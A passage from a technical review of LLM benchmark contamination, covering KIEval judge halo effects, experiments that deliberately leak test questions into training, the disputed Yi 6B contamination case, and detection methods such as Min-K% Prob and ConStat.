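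Reducing halo doesn't necessarily make marks more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge nine sets of texts, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The detailed results differed, but the main conclusions about how well the judges performed stayed the same. The study measured agreement with human labels, not halo, so it doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result. It does suggest that separate calls won't fix most of a judge's mistakes.

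Separate calls also cost more. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises far less than the number of calls, but the increase might be larger for KIEval because its judge has to reread the whole conversation each time. At 2024 prices, six separate calls for each reply could raise the cost of the judge's reading from about $15 to as much as $93 per candidate and dataset. Leaving the judge's comments on the other criteria out of each call could reduce this cost.

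### Whether itemised rubrics help

Small yes-or-no items should reduce the influence of the judge's general impression. A judge can answer "Does the reply tell the user to call an ambulance?" from the text, whereas "How good is the logic?" requires an overall assessment. Rao and Callison-Burch cite CheckEval, earlier work in which yes-or-no checklists raised agreement.

However, this is not direct evidence that checklists reduce halo. Rao and Callison-Burch's yes-or-no items and graded scales came from different sets of texts, so any difference between them could be due to the texts rather than the format. A better test would be to score the edited texts from Hu and colleagues with both a checklist and a scale.

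Overlap can also come from the items themselves. When physicians reviewed the draft of JHealthBench-L, they often asked to split criteria that combined several requirements, or to remove duplicates. If two items reward advice to call an ambulance, a reply gets credit twice for the same sentence, even if the grader judges each item correctly. A checklist may also miss an error that nobody thought to include, though a broad accuracy criterion could still catch it.

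Criteria that overlap can still be worth keeping. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria. Every pair of criteria had a correlation of at least 0.45, but each criterion added something to the decision about whether the work was acceptable. Overlap matters more when scores are averaged. If KIEval's five criteria were weighted equally, 40% of the total would go to accuracy and logic, which are nearly the same score.

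KIEval's logic score could be more distinct from its accuracy score if the judge decided only whether each conclusion would follow if the candidate's statements were true. The earlier reply about metal having no electrons should then fail on accuracy but pass on logic. A judge that fails such replies on both is not scoring the two criteria separately.

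## What leaked test questions do to accuracy and to interview results

A model trained on leaked test questions can have higher benchmark accuracy because it has memorised the answers or because it has learned something about the subject. Only learning about the subject should also help it answer new questions, such as the follow-ups in an interview.

Researchers measure the effect of leaked test questions by deliberately exposing a model to them and comparing it with a version that hasn't seen them. The papers on KIEval, *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* and JudgeAgent each describe such an experiment. The experiments used different kinds of new question, and their results don't fully agree.

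### Training Llama 2 on the ARC-Challenge test

Yu and colleagues made three versions of the pre-trained Llama 2 7B model. They fine-tuned the clean version on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, to teach it to chat. For the second version, they added the ARC-Challenge test questions and answers to this fine-tuning data as prompts and responses. For the third, they trained the model on the test questions and answers as ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on ShareGPT. Every training run went through its data four times.

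GPT-4 then interviewed each version, starting from ARC-Challenge questions. The last row of the table shows Meta's chat version of the same model for comparison.

| Version | Benchmark accuracy | KIEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Leak in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 |
| Leak in pre-training | 76.8 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 57.8 | 77.9 |

Both leaks raised accuracy and lowered the KIEval score, and the leak with the larger accuracy gain also caused the larger KIEval drop. The contaminated versions scored much higher on accuracy than Meta's chat model, but 22 and 27 points below it in the interview.

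The pre-training leak raised accuracy by 24 points from 52.8, a gain of 45%, and the fine-tuning leak raised it by 17 points, or 32%. Yu and colleagues describe the gain as more than 45%, which fits only the pre-training leak. They also describe the contaminated versions as doing "slightly worse" in the interview, which understates a fall of 15.1 points. The gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on the same dataset is smaller, at 11.4 points.

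The pre-training leak came later in training than most accidental leaks do. Llama 2 saw the test questions after it had finished its ordinary pre-training, with only the chat data to follow. When Kocyigit and Yildirim planted test questions early in a longer training run, the score inflation could almost disappear by the end.

### Which marks fell

Memorising alone should leave the KIEval score roughly unchanged, because the clean version hadn't learned the material either. A fall means that the extra training also did some harm. The scores for each criterion give an idea of what it harmed:

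| Criterion | Clean | Leak in fine-tuning | Leak in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.7 | 52.8 | 50.8 |
| Logic | 62.1 | 52.3 | 49.9 |
| Relevance | 84.4 | 72.8 | 65.6 |
| Coherence | 69.2 | 60.2 | 54.5 |
| Conciseness | 70.6 | 57.7 | 49.0 |

After either leak, accuracy fell least, and conciseness and relevance fell most. After the pre-training leak, accuracy fell 10.9 points and conciseness fell 21.6. The training therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation at least as much as its knowledge. The interviews also ended earlier on average, because the contaminated versions tended to drift off topic or keep repeating the same wrong claim.

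The experiment doesn't include a model trained on ARC's separate training questions, which have the same format and cover the same subjects as the test questions. Such a model would show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from practice with this kind of question and how much from having seen the answers. It would also show whether heavy training on short multiple-choice answers harms conversation even without a leak.

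### Leaking MT-Bench

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a leak can inflate a score that comes from a judge instead of an answer key. They trained the clean model further on 80 examples that paired MT-Bench prompts with GPT-4's answers.

| Version | ARC-Challenge accuracy | MT-Bench (out of 10) | KIEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.35 | 3.96 | 62.60 |
| After the MT-Bench leak | 52.25 | 5.75 | 57.46 |

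After the leak, the model's MT-Bench score rose by 45%, from below all seven candidates in the main KIEval results to above Yi 6B and MPT 7B. Using a judge therefore does not protect against contamination if the questions are fixed.

Most MT-Bench questions have no single right answer, so the leaked answers were ones written by GPT-4, which was also the judge. The model's MT-Bench score may have risen because it learned to write more like GPT-4. Training another copy on 80 GPT-4 answers to unrelated prompts would have tested this. But GPT-4 also judged the KIEval interviews, where the model's score fell, so a general improvement in style is unlikely to explain the whole MT-Bench gain.

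The KIEval result in this table is weaker evidence than the ARC-Challenge result, because KIEval doesn't take its seed questions from MT-Bench, so the leak gave the model nothing to recall in the interview. The result shows that the gain on MT-Bench didn't carry over to other conversations.

### Two scores for the same clean model

The clean model has a KIEval score of 66.3 in the ARC-Challenge experiment and 62.6 in the MT-Bench experiment. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The model's benchmark accuracy also differs slightly, at 52.8 and 52.35, so they may have trained or tested it twice.

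Training can't be the only source of such differences, because Meta's chat model also has two KIEval scores on ARC-Challenge, 74.4 in the main results and 77.9 here, and its accuracy rose from 55.7 to 57.8. Yu and colleagues didn't train this model, so the testing must have changed, perhaps in the solved examples in the prompt or the sample of seed questions.

KIEval scores for what should be the same model can thus differ by 3.5 points or more. The 5.1-point drop after the MT-Bench leak isn't much larger, so it could be partly noise. The drops of 10.2 and 15.1 points after the ARC-Challenge leaks are harder to explain as noise, although each comes from a single trained model.

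### Rewritten versions of leaked MATH problems

*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* tested only the rewriting step of its interview, without follow-up questions. The researchers used OLMoE and Zephyr 7B, two small models with public training data. They trained seven versions of each, going through the data ten times.

The three clean versions learned from MATH's training questions, from GSM8K (a set of simpler word problems), or from both. The four contaminated versions learned from MATH's test questions, either alone or mixed with other data. The table shows the share of problems each version solved in the original and rewritten forms:

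| Training data | OLMoE, original | OLMoE, rewritten | Zephyr, original | Zephyr, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training questions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| MATH training questions and GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Clean average | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MATH test questions | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| MATH test and training questions | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
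| MATH test questions and general instructions | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| MATH test questions and GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Contaminated average, as published | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

The published averages for the contaminated models seem to leave out the versions trained on test questions alone. Including them gives 0.73 and 0.11 for OLMoE, and 0.47 and 0.11 for Zephyr, so the conclusion stays the same.

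Rewriting the problems removed most of the contaminated models' advantage. In the published averages, contaminated OLMoE led clean OLMoE by 0.61 on the original problems and 0.07 on the rewritten ones, while contaminated Zephyr's lead shrank from 0.34 to 0.09. Contaminated OLMoE still solved more than twice as many rewritten problems as the clean versions, and contaminated Zephyr about five times as many, although the researchers call the contaminated and clean models comparable after rewriting.

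Adding the test questions to the MATH training questions raised OLMoE's score on rewritten problems from 0.05 to 0.15 and Zephyr's from 0.01 to 0.17. Both versions of each model had trained on MATH, so familiarity with the style of its problems doesn't fully explain the remaining gain, although the contaminated version had trained on more problems.

A memorised solution can also help with a rewritten problem. In the cake problem, where GPT-4o replaced 1.5 cups of flour with *y*, a model that remembers multiplying 1.5 by 5 only has to put *y* in place of 1.5. That substitution takes some understanding, but much less than solving the problem from scratch.

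In at least one case, the original numbers seem to have helped a model solve a rewritten question. GPT-4o had replaced four numbers under a square root with *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*. In the published interview, Llama-3.1-70B credited its correct solution to the exact values 104, 468, 144 and 2006, which aren't in the rewritten question. The model may have got them from a hint. But if GPT-4o accepts answers based on the original numbers, a model that has memorised the problem still has an advantage after the rewriting.

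Mixing other data with the leaked questions reduced their effect, sometimes greatly. Zephyr solved 61% of the original problems after training on the test questions alone, and 19% when the training data also included general instructions. A real fine-tuning set contains far more unrelated material than most of these mixtures, so an accidental leak would often have a smaller effect.

The researchers repeated the experiment on DepthQA, where a model's score is the share of its factual statements that are correct. Clean OLMoE scored 0.70 on the original questions and 0.71 on new ones. The contaminated versions scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the originals and between 0.70 and 0.80 on the new questions. The leak barely raised Zephyr's score on the originals, from 0.84 to at most 0.87, while its score on new questions went from 0.80 to between 0.83 and 0.88.

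These small gains on new DepthQA questions may reflect real learning, because the leak included the reference text that answers each new question. For example, a model that learned from a passage about straight lines may also know what parallel lines are.

### New questions from related texts

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-following models on test questions from MedQA and from MultiHop-RAG, whose questions require facts from several news articles. They compared each fine-tuned model with its original, first on the leaked questions and then on new ones that JudgeAgent wrote from related texts. To reduce the effect of chance, every model answered each question five times and got credit only if at least three answers were right.

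The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the leak:

| Dataset and model | Leaked questions | New, round 1 | New, round 2 | New, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Llama 3 8B | 62.2 → 82.5 | 69.9 → 65.6 | 67.7 → 65.8 | 69.8 → 65.4 |
| MedQA, Mistral 7B | 57.9 → 62.7 | 59.4 → 53.2 | 58.8 → 52.0 | 57.0 → 52.0 |
| MedQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 → 94.2 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 75.4 → 75.8 | 77.3 → 77.3 |
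| MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B | 48.8 → 88.5 | 28.3 → 29.6 | 28.4 → 29.2 | 29.2 → 29.8 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Mistral 7B | 59.5 → 92.2 | 37.8 → 32.7 | 38.6 → 32.6 | 37.2 → 32.6 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.3 → 88.9 | 20.6 → 26.6 | 21.6 → 25.6 | 21.5 → 24.8 |

On the leaked questions, accuracy rose by 5 to 20 points for MedQA and by 33 to 43 points for MultiHop-RAG. On the new questions, most of these gains disappeared. Mistral got worse on both datasets and Llama 3 got worse on MedQA, which again suggests that the extra training did some harm.

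Qwen2.5 is the exception, keeping a gain on MultiHop-RAG of 6.0 points in the first round, 3.9 in the second and 3.3 in the third. JudgeAgent's questions can move further from the seed questions with each round, so the shrinking gain would make sense if Qwen2.5 had learned some facts about the people and companies in the leaked questions. It may also have learned the form of answer MultiHop-RAG requires, since the original model had no practice with the dataset.

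The comparison may be flawed because JudgeAgent adapts its difficulty to the candidate, and a contaminated candidate does very well on the seed questions. Assuming its answers are independent of each other, Llama 3 at its MultiHop-RAG accuracy would get all three seed questions right, and so start with a Hard question, in about 12% of interviews before the leak and 69% after it. If Shi and colleagues interviewed each version separately, the contaminated versions faced harder questions, which could hide some real learning.

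Their notation suggests that both versions answered the same new questions, in which case the problem doesn't arise. They don't say so explicitly.

### How much is memorising and how much is learning

The three experiments differ in how far the new questions are from the leaked ones and in what the clean models had learned:

| Experiment | New questions | Extra training of the clean models | Effect of the leak on new questions |
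|---|---|---|---|
| KIEval, ARC-Challenge | Follow-ups written during the interview | Chat data | −10.2 and −15.1 points |
| *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, MATH | The leaked problems with a number or detail removed | MATH training questions, GSM8K or both | +7 and +9 points on average |
| JudgeAgent | Questions on related texts | None | From −6.8 to +6.0 points |

All three show that a leak can raise a benchmark score far more than it improves answers to other questions. Their results differ on whether it helps with new questions. It helped with the rewritten MATH problems, which are closest to the leaked ones, but made little difference or did harm in most of the JudgeAgent tests, and lowered the score in KIEval. The models, subjects and scoring also differ, so these results don't prove that the benefit shrinks as questions become less like the leaked ones.

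JudgeAgent's results are easier to interpret as a measure of knowledge than KIEval's because they depend only on whether answers are correct. A KIEval score also falls when a model rambles or drifts off topic. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on test sets contributes "mere memorization", but a model could learn some science from the leaked questions and still score lower because it has become worse at conversation.

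A better control can separate the gain from practising a task from the gain from seeing its answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoreEval*, did this with eight open models of 6 to 14 billion parameters and five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a tweet is ironic. They calculated two gains:

δ₁ = *P*(test) − *P*(no training)

δ₂ = *P*(training and test) − *P*(training)

Here *P* is the model's macro-F1 score after training on the sets in brackets. The first gain, δ₁, includes whatever the model learns about the task from the test set. The second, δ₂, mostly excludes this, because both models have already learned from the training set.

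Zhao and colleagues measured both gains on the original test items, on reworded ones, and on ones they had updated with facts from recent news. The table shows averages over the eight models, calculated from the published results:

| Test items | δ₁, in points | δ₂, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Reworded | 11.9 | 2.0 |
| Updated with new facts | 7.3 | 1.0 |

Two thirds of the leak's apparent effect on the original items disappears when the comparison model has also been trained on the task. The test set still adds 7.6 points beyond the gain from the training set, but only 1.0 point of that carries over to the updated items. The models therefore learned a good deal about the task from the test set, but they could have learned most of it from the training set, and the additional gain came mostly from memorisation.

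The clean models in KIEval and JudgeAgent had no special practice on the benchmark, so the gains on leaked questions in both studies may include some practice effect. That effect was small in the MATH experiment, where model versions trained on the MATH training questions solved only 10% of the original test problems.

The gain also depends on the leak including the answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models on the test texts without the labels, the average effect was close to zero and more often negative than positive. They tested only classification, where the text seldom reveals the label. The DepthQA results suggest that a leaked passage that explains a subject could help more.

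Rewording test questions offers less protection when the leaked version is itself a paraphrase. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports that training vision-language models on paraphrased test questions raised their scores on the originals. The models had never seen the original wording, so they must have remembered more than a string of words.

The clearest evidence of wider benefits comes from *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models. Its developers deliberately mixed benchmark test sets into mid-training, a late stage of pre-training, and then tested the models on benchmarks they had left out. To their surprise, some of those scores also rose, by up to 17 points on CareQA, a set of healthcare questions. Scores did not fall on any of the chosen tasks.

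This contradicts the broader claim by Yu and colleagues that contamination brings "no contribution or even negative effect" to a model's understanding. How the test questions enter training may explain much of the difference. Training repeatedly on a small set of test questions can damage a model, but the same questions in a large and varied mixture may help it learn as other training data does. The gain on CareQA may still come partly from general practice with multiple-choice questions rather than from medical knowledge.

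### Larger models and reasoning models

The six models in the three interview experiments all have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, which writes out a long solution before answering. More recent studies address some of these limitations, but mostly with ordinary test questions instead of interviews.

The inflation seems to grow with model size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, δ₂ on the original items was 4.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 7.2 for Qwen2.5 14B, and it was 7.7 for Yi 1.5 6B and 10.7 for Yi 1.5 9B. The gaps between sizes were much smaller on the updated items. Larger models therefore appear to memorise more from the same leak, at least up to 14 billion parameters.

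A leak also inflates the scores of models trained to reason. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how Qwen2.5 7B scored on six mathematics and science benchmarks after fine-tuning on each of three training sets. The model averaged 42.5% with 15,000 clean examples and 53.3% with 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, a slightly smaller set in total. With 1.2 million clean examples, it averaged 61.2%.

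The leak thus raised scores by more than half as much as an 80-fold increase in clean data. On Minerva Math, the contaminated model beat the one trained on 1.2 million examples, by 44.5% to 37.5%. But it still got many leaked questions wrong. On the 2025 questions of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, its score rose from 21.7% to only 40.0%, and on AMC23, an easier one, it stayed at 77.5%. Memorised answers may be harder to use when a model has to produce a long solution, though more copies of the questions might have raised the scores further. The comparison covers only the leaked benchmarks, so it can't show whether the model also improved on new problems.

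For very large models, researchers usually have to look for signs of existing leaks. Reddy and Karmakar gave six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 100 MMLU questions in their original form and in versions that refer to the subject indirectly. With the indirect wording, accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, two subjects in which the researchers had also found many of the questions online.

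The drop is similar in kind to the one for rewritten MATH problems, but there is no uncontaminated version of DeepSeek-R1 to compare it with. Indirect wording can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it. The 100 questions cover six subjects, so the figures for law and ethics are based on very few.

DeepSeek-R1 may also have memorized the test differently from the small models. When Reddy and Karmakar probed its recall of 513 MMLU questions, it partly reconstructed 76.6% of them but reproduced none exactly. If a large model has memorized a question's substance but not its wording, rewriting the question may remove less of the model's advantage than it did for OLMoE.

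## Whether a gap between accuracy and interview score proves contamination

After Yu and colleagues trained models on ARC-Challenge test questions, benchmark accuracy went up and KIEval scores went down. They suggest that a model whose accuracy is much better than its interview scores can therefore be suspected of having seen the test. But an interview score can be low for many other reasons.

### Fitting a line

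Yu and colleagues plot each candidate model's accuracy on a dataset against its KIEval score and fit a straight line to the points. The line shows the typical KIEval score for a given accuracy. They take a point far above the line, such as GPT-3.5's, to mean that the benchmark misses some of the model's ability, and a point far below it as a possible sign of contamination.

KIEval's contaminated models can be used to check whether contamination produces a gap between accuracy and interview score. A line relating ARC-Challenge accuracy to KIEval score, fitted to the main candidates' published results without the suspect Yi 6B, predicts a KIEval score of 82 for the model with the fine-tuning leak and 86 for the one with the pre-training leak. The first scored 26 points below its prediction and the second 35 points below. The clean version was 5 points below the line, and Meta's chat version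 of the same base model was 4 points above it.

The line therefore separates the known leaks from the other two models, but these were heavy leaks. To accuse a model of contamination, we also need to know how often a clean model falls far below the line, and two versions of Llama 2 7B aren't enough to establish that.

### The case of Yi 6B

Of the seven main candidates, Yu and colleagues suspect only Yi 6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, of contamination. It answered 71.5% of C-Eval's Chinese exam questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for GPT-3.5, but scored only 55.6 in the C-Eval interviews, compared with 83.3 for GPT-3.5.

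The correlation between accuracy and KIEval score on C-Eval is 0.427 with all seven candidates and 0.924 without Yi 6B. The table shows the same comparison for every dataset. The predicted scores come from a line fitted to the published results of the other six candidates.

| Dataset | Yi 6B's accuracy | Its KIEval score | Predicted KIEval score | Correlation with Yi 6B | Correlation without it |
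|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.7 | 83.8 | 91.0 | 0.892 | 0.934 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.0 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 0.839 | 0.940 |
| MMLU | 61.9 | 86.5 | 92.9 | 0.814 | 0.876 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 68.7 | 83.7 | 0.686 | 0.862 |
| C-Eval | 71.5 | 55.6 | 108.6 | 0.427 | 0.924 |

Yi 6B is below the line on all five datasets, but the gap is very large only on C-Eval. The jump in correlation when Yi 6B is removed adds little evidence, because removing the most unusual of seven points nearly always raises a correlation, whatever made that point unusual.

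The C-Eval prediction of 108.6 for Yi 6B is also impossible, because KIEval scores stop at 100. GPT-3.5 had the highest C-Eval accuracy among the other six candidates, and the line has to extend 20 points past it to reach Yi 6B. GPT-3.5 also strongly affects the slope. Without it, the prediction for Yi 6B drops to 84.2, which is still 29 points above the model's actual score, so the result does need an explanation.

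Language may be part of the explanation. 01.AI trained Yi on both English and Chinese, while Llama 2, Mistral and MPT learned mainly from English text. Yi's Chinese training could produce a high C-Eval accuracy without any leak. It explains the low interview score less well, unless the interviews were in English, like KIEval's published prompts. In that case, Yi 6B would have had to discuss Chinese exam material in another language.

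Yu and colleagues express only "concern over potential data contamination". Yi 6B's training data isn't public, so they couldn't search it for C-Eval questions.

### Other reasons for a low interview score

Yi 6B seems to be weak at conversation in general. Its MT-Bench score of 4.86 was the lowest of the seven candidates, and its AlpacaEval result was the second lowest. Neither test uses C-Eval questions, so a C-Eval leak would not directly explain these results. In the KIEval interviews, Yi 6B scored higher than Mistral 7B for accuracy on three of the five datasets, but lower for conciseness on all five.

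The results for the deliberately contaminated models don't show that a gap proves contamination, because their large losses on relevance and conciseness suggest that the training also made them worse at conversation. A contaminated model and a clean model with poor chat training may therefore get similar scores.

Chat training alone can change a KIEval score more than a leak does. Yu and colleagues' clean model and Meta's chat model both come from Llama 2 7B, yet Meta's scored 11.6 points higher. The fine-tuning leak cost 10.2 points. The two differences also have different profiles:

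| Criterion | Lead of Meta's chat model over the clean model | Loss from the fine-tuning leak |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.6 | 8.9 |
| Logic | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Relevance | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| Coherence | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Conciseness | 3.4 | 12.9 |

Meta's model was furthest ahead on accuracy and logic, the two criteria that seem closest to knowledge. How a model learned to chat therefore affects how much of its knowledge it shows in an interview, as well as its style. Low conciseness is not a reliable sign of a leak, because Llama 2 70B also scored low on it and each column in the table compares only two models.

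Long conversations are a further problem for many models. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six generation tasks. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived over several turns than when they came all at once. The models' best performance (their aptitude) fell somewhat, but their reliability fell much more. Once they made a mistake, they tended not to recover.

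The 39% drop comes from conversations in which the user leaves out necessary details and supplies them later, so it is not an estimate for KIEval, where each question should mostly make sense as it stands. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop comes from models misreading what the user wants rather than from a lack of ability. The same misreading could happen in KIEval if the candidate takes a probing question as a request to change its answer.

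### A control that would separate the explanations

The most direct control is a set of new questions, written after the candidate's training ended and as close as possible to the old ones in subject and style. The candidate would take both sets as multiple-choice tests and as interviews. For Yi 6B, this would mean new Chinese exam questions. Each explanation leads to a different expected result:

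| Explanation | Multiple-choice accuracy | Interview score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions | Much lower on the new questions | Low on both sets |
| Weak conversation in general | Similar on both sets | Low on both sets from the first round |
| Trouble with long conversations | Similar on both sets | Low on both sets, mainly in later rounds |

Several other models would also have to answer both sets of questions, in case the new ones are harder. More than one explanation can be true of the same model. The multiple-choice results alone would show whether Yi 6B's accuracy is inflated, so the interviews are needed only to explain its low KIEval score.

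A similar control would work for the deliberately contaminated models. Researchers could leak half of the test questions and then start interviews from both halves. If the scores fell equally, the training would have damaged the model's general ability to converse. If they fell only for the leaked half, the memorised answers would probably be interfering with the model's responses.

### Average loss and Min-K% Prob

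Other methods look for traces of a leak in the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a test question. The simplest uses the average loss. For a text of *T* tokens, this is

−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to token *x*ₜ after reading the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model predicts the text well. If it is much lower on test questions than on similar questions the model hasn't seen, the model has probably trained on the test questions.

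Min-K% Prob averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the K% of tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few very unlikely words, and memorised text contains fewer. If a question has ten tokens and K is 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −4.26. If the model has memorised the question and its two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.41.

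Yu and colleagues used both methods to compare ARC-Challenge's test questions with its training questions, which they had not leaked. The last column of the table gives the AUC for Min-K% Prob. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen test question gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen training question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Loss on training questions | Loss on test questions | Min-K% AUC |
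|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.12 | 3.10 | 0.53 |
| Leak in fine-tuning | 4.05 | 3.95 | 0.54 |
| Leak in pre-training | 3.88 | 2.02 | 0.89 |
| Meta's chat version | 3.05 | 3.01 | 0.55 |

Both methods clearly detect the pre-training leak but miss the fine-tuning leak, even though fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 17 points. Yu and colleagues think they miss it because fine-tuning trains the model only on its response, which was very short here. A question may have fifty tokens and its answer only one or two, so memorising the answer hardly changes the average. Scoring just the answer might work better, but a model that knows the subject will also assign the right answer a high probability.

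The result for the pre-training leak may be too optimistic for real pre-training, where a model often sees a text only once among trillions of tokens. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) used 11 open models with known training data to test how well several detectors could separate whole datasets in the training data from datasets that appeared later. The AUC was 0.585 for average loss and 0.599 for Min-K% Prob. A low loss may only mean that a text is easy to predict.

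Lau and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a model with itself. They have it predict the next token twice, once with related passages from the same dataset in the prompt and once without. The passages usually help with unfamiliar text, but they can disrupt the recall of memorised text. For one patent document that the small model Pythia-410M had trained on, adding the passages corrected 2 predictions and made 11 correct ones wrong. For a patent document from 2025, it corrected 10 and made 1 wrong.

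This method reached an AUC of 0.952 without using the model's probabilities. But all the unseen datasets were newer than the training data, so some of the difference could reflect changes in the texts over time.

The method also gave no clear answers for five larger models available through public interfaces. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made the test unreliable. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the method did not clearly separate datasets they had probably seen from datasets published in 2026. When a model already predicts almost every token correctly, the added passages can change its predictions very little. Lau and colleagues also warn that a model's outputs alone can't prove that its developer trained it on particular data.

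### Tests with a stated error rate

An AUC describes how well a detector works on average, but someone accusing a particular model also needs to know how likely a false alarm is. In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) offer a statistical test for this. They define contamination by its effect, as a benchmark score higher than the model's results on similar questions would justify.

They give about 20 reference models the original benchmark and a second set of questions, then fit a curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the second set. In their illustration, the suspect model gets 60% on the second set, which predicts 37% on the original benchmark. It actually gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

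Dekoninck and colleagues test whether chance could explain the gap by repeating the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and reference models. This gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the score were not inflated. In the illustration, the p-value is 0.01%. When they check many models, they also apply a correction meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the models they flag.

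The meaning of a gap depends on the second set of questions. If it contains the same questions in different words, a gap shows that the model depends on the original wording. If it contains new questions in the same style, a gap shows that the model does better on the particular questions in the benchmark. A gap is harder to interpret if the second set is a different benchmark for the same task.

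Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had contaminated through fine-tuning. With new questions, ConStat detected 98% of them. With reworded questions, it detected 89% of the 46 models that were trained on the original wording. Min-K% Prob detected 71% and 85% of the same groups, respectively, although the researchers had tuned its threshold on clean questions, which an outside auditor would not have. Min-K% Prob can therefore detect some fine-tuning leaks, so Yu and colleagues' broader conclusion that existing methods cannot do so is too strong.

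KIEval's line is similar to a ConStat comparison with a different benchmark, but it uses only seven models and has no error rate. Assuming a straight line is also a problem. In simulations by Dekoninck and colleagues, a test that did so often flagged uncontaminated models when the true relation was curved.

A difference in format can also produce a gap without contamination. The small model Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect this is mainly because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer. A multiple-choice test and a five-round interview differ even more in format.

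ConStat found no significant inflation for Yi 6B on any benchmark tested, but the larger Yi 34B showed an inflation of 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 6.5 on HellaSwag. These results don't settle whether Yi 6B was contaminated, because ConStat tested the base models and did not include C-Eval, while KIEval used the chat version of Yi 6B.

ConStat also flagged the chat version of Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag and estimated that its score was inflated by 3.4 points. Meta had already reported this contamination. Llama 2 70B is one of the six models behind the line that makes Yi 6B look suspicious, so that line doesn't come only from uncontaminated models.

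Even a significant ConStat result doesn't prove that a model trained on test questions. A developer who makes many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best benchmark score can inflate the score without any leak. Dekoninck and colleagues think this may have happened with three small models at the top of a public leaderboard.

A different test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a random order. A model that was not trained on the benchmark file should show no such difference, so the false-alarm rate is easy to calculate. A positive result would point to training on the file. But Dekoninck and colleagues note that tests like this work only if the original order leaked along with the questions, and an auditor needs access to the model's probabilities.

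### Private question banks

Keeping the questions secret can prevent many leaks. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) describes a private bank of more than 220,000 Chinese academic questions. Each evaluation uses a sample from the bank, and a judge model ranks the candidate models. The rankings hardly changed when the researchers drew new samples.

A bank like this could have provided the new Chinese exam questions needed to check Yi 6B. Even if the model scored much lower on the private questions than on C-Eval, that would not prove contamination, since the private questions might be harder. A ConStat-style comparison with other models would be needed to correct for any difference in difficulty.

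Keeping a benchmark private also makes its results harder to verify independently, as Al-Lawati and colleagues warn. The LLMEval-Fair researchers have since published their whole bank of 220,000 questions so that others can reproduce their work, so later models may train on it. Memorising that many questions is harder than memorising the 1,172 in the ARC-Challenge test set, but researchers can no longer be sure that a model hasn't seen the questions it is tested on.

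Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions as a model's internal numerical representations instead of as text. After conversion, other models could answer the questions but, in theory, could not learn from them. This is still a proposal and depends on the conversion preserving each question's meaning from one model to another.

### Detecting leaks in reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. The model doesn't learn to imitate a given text, so a leaked question may not become more probable to it. Without that increase in probability, average loss and Min-K% Prob lack the signal they rely on.

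In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) leaked mathematics competition problems and logic puzzles into training during reinforcement learning post-training, then tried to detect them. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.49 on one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.42 on another, so it was no better than guessing.

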